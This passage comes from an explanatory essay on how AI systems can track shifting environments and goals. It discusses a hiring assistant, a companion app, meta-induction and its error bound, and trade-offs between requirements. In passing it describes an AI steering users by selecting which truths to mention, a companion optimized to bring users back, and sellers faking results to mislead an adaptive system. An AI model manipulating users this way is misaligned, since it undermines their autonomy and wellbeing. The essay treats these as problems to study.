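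Slow change is even harder to detect. A companion app that compares each week with the week before may never find anything unusual, even while a user's evenings with friends drop from four a month to none. It would need a fixed baseline, such as her own account of her life when she signed up. One pattern that might justify an alarm is wanting the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues found in 23% of participants.

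After a warning that the setting has changed, the cautious response isn't always obvious. A hiring assistant could tell the employer that letters have changed and rank applicants by their work histories in the meantime. That might disadvantage newcomers, but the employer can reverse it next week. For a companion AI with a user in distress, neither going silent nor carrying on as before is cautious. Dai similarly argued that refusing to switch off the computer game with the accidental creatures could also be a serious mistake, if the creatures didn't matter and the computer had better uses. A cautious response requires a safe fallback, and for companionship someone has to arrange one in advance, such as a human on call.

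### Learning which rule to use

A system could also carry several rules and shift its trust between them as their results come in. The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn have studied this under the name of meta-induction, which means learning from past success which ways of predicting to rely on. In one standard version, each rule receives a share of the weight that depends on its errors so far:

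share of rule i = exp(-η × errors of rule i) / (the same expression summed over all the rules)

Here η sets how heavily the system penalizes errors. Unlike the players in Rieskamp's theory, a meta-inductive system scores every rule on every occasion, including those it didn't follow.

This method has a mathematical guarantee. With m rules and n predictions, a well-chosen η and a suitable way of scoring errors between 0 and 1, the system's average error exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

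√(ln(m) / (2 × n))

With four rules and 1,000 predictions, that is about 0.026. The guarantee holds however the results come about, even if an opponent chooses them, and no other proposal here has a comparable guarantee.

But the guarantee compares the system with the best single rule over the whole period, which can be a low standard after a sudden change. Suppose that following letters picks the better worker 80% of the time for 1,000 hires and 50% of the time after that, while following work histories is right 70% of the time throughout. After 1,000 hires, letters are ahead by 100 correct choices. Work histories then gain one correct choice on letters every five hires, so a system that followed the rule with the better total record would take 500 more hires to switch. If it counted only the last 100 hires, it would switch after about 34. But even before the change, work histories would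 then have the better record by chance about one time in 20.

Schurz and Thorn accept that no method of choosing between rules is best in every environment. How much a system should remember depends on how often the world changes, so even the method of choosing between rules is only ecologically rational.

Meta-induction also requires knowing how well each rule would have done, but employers see results only for the applicants they hire. An employer who follows the letters never learns how the applicant with the best work history would have performed. A site that pools results from thousands of employers can partly fill the gap, because some of them will have hired that kind of applicant. In the companionship case, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. If the system is scored on whether the user comes back tomorrow, it will reliably find the rule that brings her back. A developer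 can't use meta-induction to determine whether that was worth achieving, or to discover a rule that nobody put on the list.

### Requirements, and where they collide

The proposals have different strengths, and a workable target would probably borrow from most of them. The hiring case is the best support for separating a system's beliefs about goals from its beliefs about cues. If the assistant knows that the employer wants able workers, it could stop relying on letters within weeks but remain slow to decide that she wants something else.

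It also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system or from the people who gain from a cue. Tests of kettles and completed jobs are good sources because their results don't depend on how an option is presented. Where no such results exist, the next best evidence is the judgement of people who have spent time away from the system. AI's persuasive effect fades, which is a reason to wait months instead of minutes before asking them. Limits on how far a system may change its users should come from someone other than the company that profits from the change. Support for this requirement is mostly theoretical, since nobody has yet tried an influence budget on a real product.

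These requirements conflict. An assistant that tells an employer that letters no longer mean anything will abruptly and deliberately change what she looks for in an applicant. Under Kanwal and Tran's formula, this could count as a large influence, because her practical goals are one of the layers and she might have trusted letters for another year under a baseline of minimal intervention. If a developer exempted changes that come from true information, an AI system could still steer people quite well by choosing which truths to mention. In the persuasion study, AI's arguments worked through quantity, whether or not they were accurate.

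A system that adapts quickly is easier to defraud. If it judges its rules by the last 100 results, a seller can mislead it by faking only a few dozen. Using a longer record makes it harder to mislead but slower to adapt. Since AI can both change a setting quickly and forge evidence easily, a developer can't simply accept whichever danger is smaller. Results that are hard to fake reduce this tradeoff, which is one reason to spend money on testing products such as kettles.

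Another conflict is over who may correct the system. People have to be able to fix its mistakes, as Dale and Saad recommend for values. But a user whose wishes the system has already shaped may "correct" it into giving her more of the same. Letting her set the rules in advance, like the saver who locks money away until December, respects her choice without obeying every later impulse. But it also gives her earlier self authority over her later one, and Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice shows how quickly that becomes uncomfortable.

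Results can settle many of these disputes in hiring, but in the lonely user's case somebody has to decide which results count. She has a better claim to decide than the company does, as long as she does it when the app isn't talking to her.
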